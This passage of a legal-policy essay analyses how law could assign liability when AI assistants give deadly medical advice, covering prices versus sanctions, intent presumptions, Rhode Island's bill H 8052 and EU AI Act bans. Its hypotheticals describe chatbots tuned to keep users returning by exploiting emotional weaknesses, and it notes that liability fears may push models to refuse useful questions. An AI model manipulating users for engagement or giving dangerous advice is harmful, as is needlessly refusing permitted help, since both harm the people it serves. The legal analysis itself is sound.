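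With the full multiplier, the deliberate provider would expect to pay $1.6 billion a year, or $16 per user. Because the multiplier makes the provider bear the cost of the deaths but doesn't forbid them, an owner who was rich enough and hated users enough could pay that every year and go on killing them.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do something permitted, like parking, from sanctions, which are penalties for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should prefer prices when they can measure the harm an activity does but don't know how much of the activity is worthwhile, and sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but can't easily measure the harm. A price should match the harm, so the payer's state of mind doesn't affect it. A sanction has to be large enough to make people obey, and lawmakers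 commonly increase it for people who break the rule deliberately or repeatedly.

If a provider's assistant saves 5,000 people and kills 800, the provider should pay damages for each death. Nobody knows exactly how cautious such a model should be, and the payments give the provider a reason to keep looking for the best balance. Damages aren't enough for a provider that deliberately tunes its model to kill, because no amount of that tuning is worthwhile. If that provider pays and carries on, the law has failed. That provider should be ordered to stop, with penalties that keep rising until it does.

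By this test, the Texas daily penalty looks too much like a price. At the maximum rate, it comes to $14.6 million a year, or about 15 cents per user. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, which is a true prohibition, but must wait the same 60 days before suing for one.

The knowing provider is harder to classify. A price of $1.6 billion would make it give up return visits worth $200 million, so a price would have the same result as a ban. But if the visits were worth $12 billion, the provider would pay the price and let 800 people die each year. The users who die never agreed to that exchange, and the provider could save them by undoing one change to its model. That is a good reason to forbid the change, even though the managers never wanted anyone to die. Someone who thinks only about total costs and benefits might still accept these deaths, as we accept deaths on the roads.

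### Agents without intentions

Several recent proposals would replace intent with something easier to prove. Ayres and Balkin point out that many legal rules depend on intent, which they think today's AI programs lack. Under those rules, a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, they would hold the people who design and run the program to a standard of reasonable care.

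In American defamation law, a politician who sues a journalist must show that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to ask what a language model knew. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. They think this is fair because a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

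Fear of liability might still lead the company behind the program to make the model refuse useful questions. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care limits that danger without removing it. Like ordinary negligence law, it would also treat all our providers alike except the careful one, which works well for compensation. But Ayres and Balkin propose this standard because the program has no intentions, and a court that wants to punish the managers of our deliberate provider still has to look for the managers' own intentions.

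### Rhode Island's presumption

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would have applied the first of these remedies. Developers would have had to pay for an injury, however careful they had been, if their AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime by an adult human. The bill excluded cases where the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it.

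If the tort required a state of mind, the court would presume the system had it whenever a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states. Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade group TechNet, objected that this "improperly anthropomorphizes AI systems".

The presumption concerns the model's state of mind, and our five models behave identically. If a human adviser who told a man with chest pain to wait until Monday would be negligent, all five providers, including the careful one, would owe his family $2 million, regardless of what their managers wanted.

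The bill would also have given developers an "absolute defense", even against claims under existing law, if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Suppose a provider's assistant recognises heart attacks better than most doctors do, and the provider, intending to kill patients, makes it only as good as a competent doctor. If 800 people die whom the better model would have saved, the provider could have escaped liability to all their families. The previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), offered the same defence only against strict liability, so the families could still have brought a claim for intentional harm.

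The bill did not become law in the 2026 session. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) shows that a House committee recommended on 26 March that it be held for further study. The legislature finished its work on 11 June. According to Newport Chamber's *Final 2026 Legislative Wrap-up, Or Is It?* (2026), bills that hadn't passed would remain "technically alive" if a special session were called. The Rhode Island General Assembly announced that it had approved two other bills, which set safety guidelines for chatbots on suicidal thoughts and mental health treatment.

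### Intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. They see legal intent as a tool for deciding who is responsible, and judges already infer it from conduct or assign it to companies. Their example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the contract because his words and behaviour had reasonably seemed serious.

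Under one proposal, courts would consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. To test the second factor, researchers put AI agents through 50 trials in which one approach after another failed, and none of the agents drifted from its goal. The people and companies behind the system would still be responsible for its behaviour. A court might treat the same behaviour as intentional in a lawsuit for damages but not in a criminal trial.

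Our soothing assistant would score highly on reliance and risk, and probably on being hard to explain. But its scores on all five factors would be the same whether the deliberate provider or the careful one had built it.

Another of their arguments does separate some of the providers. Gervais and Nay write that if developers program a chatbot to keep users talking, and it does so by exploiting their emotional weaknesses, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". This would cover the knowing and reckless providers, which rewarded return visits, but not the careless one, which never chose the fault. Still, the goal was to bring users back, and the deaths resulted from pursuing it. A court that calls the deaths part of the goal blurs the difference between wanting them and accepting them. That matters little when the only issue is who should pay, but it would matter if the managers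 were facing prison. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay rely mainly on recklessness and suggest that a company's refusal to run available tests may support an inference that it knew of the danger.

### A ban based on missing safeguards

The EU has adopted another approach for a different kind of harm. Two further prohibitions in the AI Act, covering systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks these bans either if producing such material is the system's "intended purpose", or if the system's design makes it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider hasn't included adequate safeguards.

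A ban on dangerous medical advice could follow the same pattern. The "intended purpose" part might not cover the deliberate provider, because the AI Act defines that term by the use for which a provider offers its system, and this provider offers a helpful assistant. The second part would cover it, and regulators would not need to establish what its managers wanted. That part would also cover the knowing and reckless providers, as well as the careless one, since a routine test would have revealed the flaw. It would not cover the careful provider, because no test known at the time would have revealed the flaw. Regulators could stop the four dangerous releases first and investigate intent afterwards, when they decide how large the fine should be and whether to call in a prosecutor.
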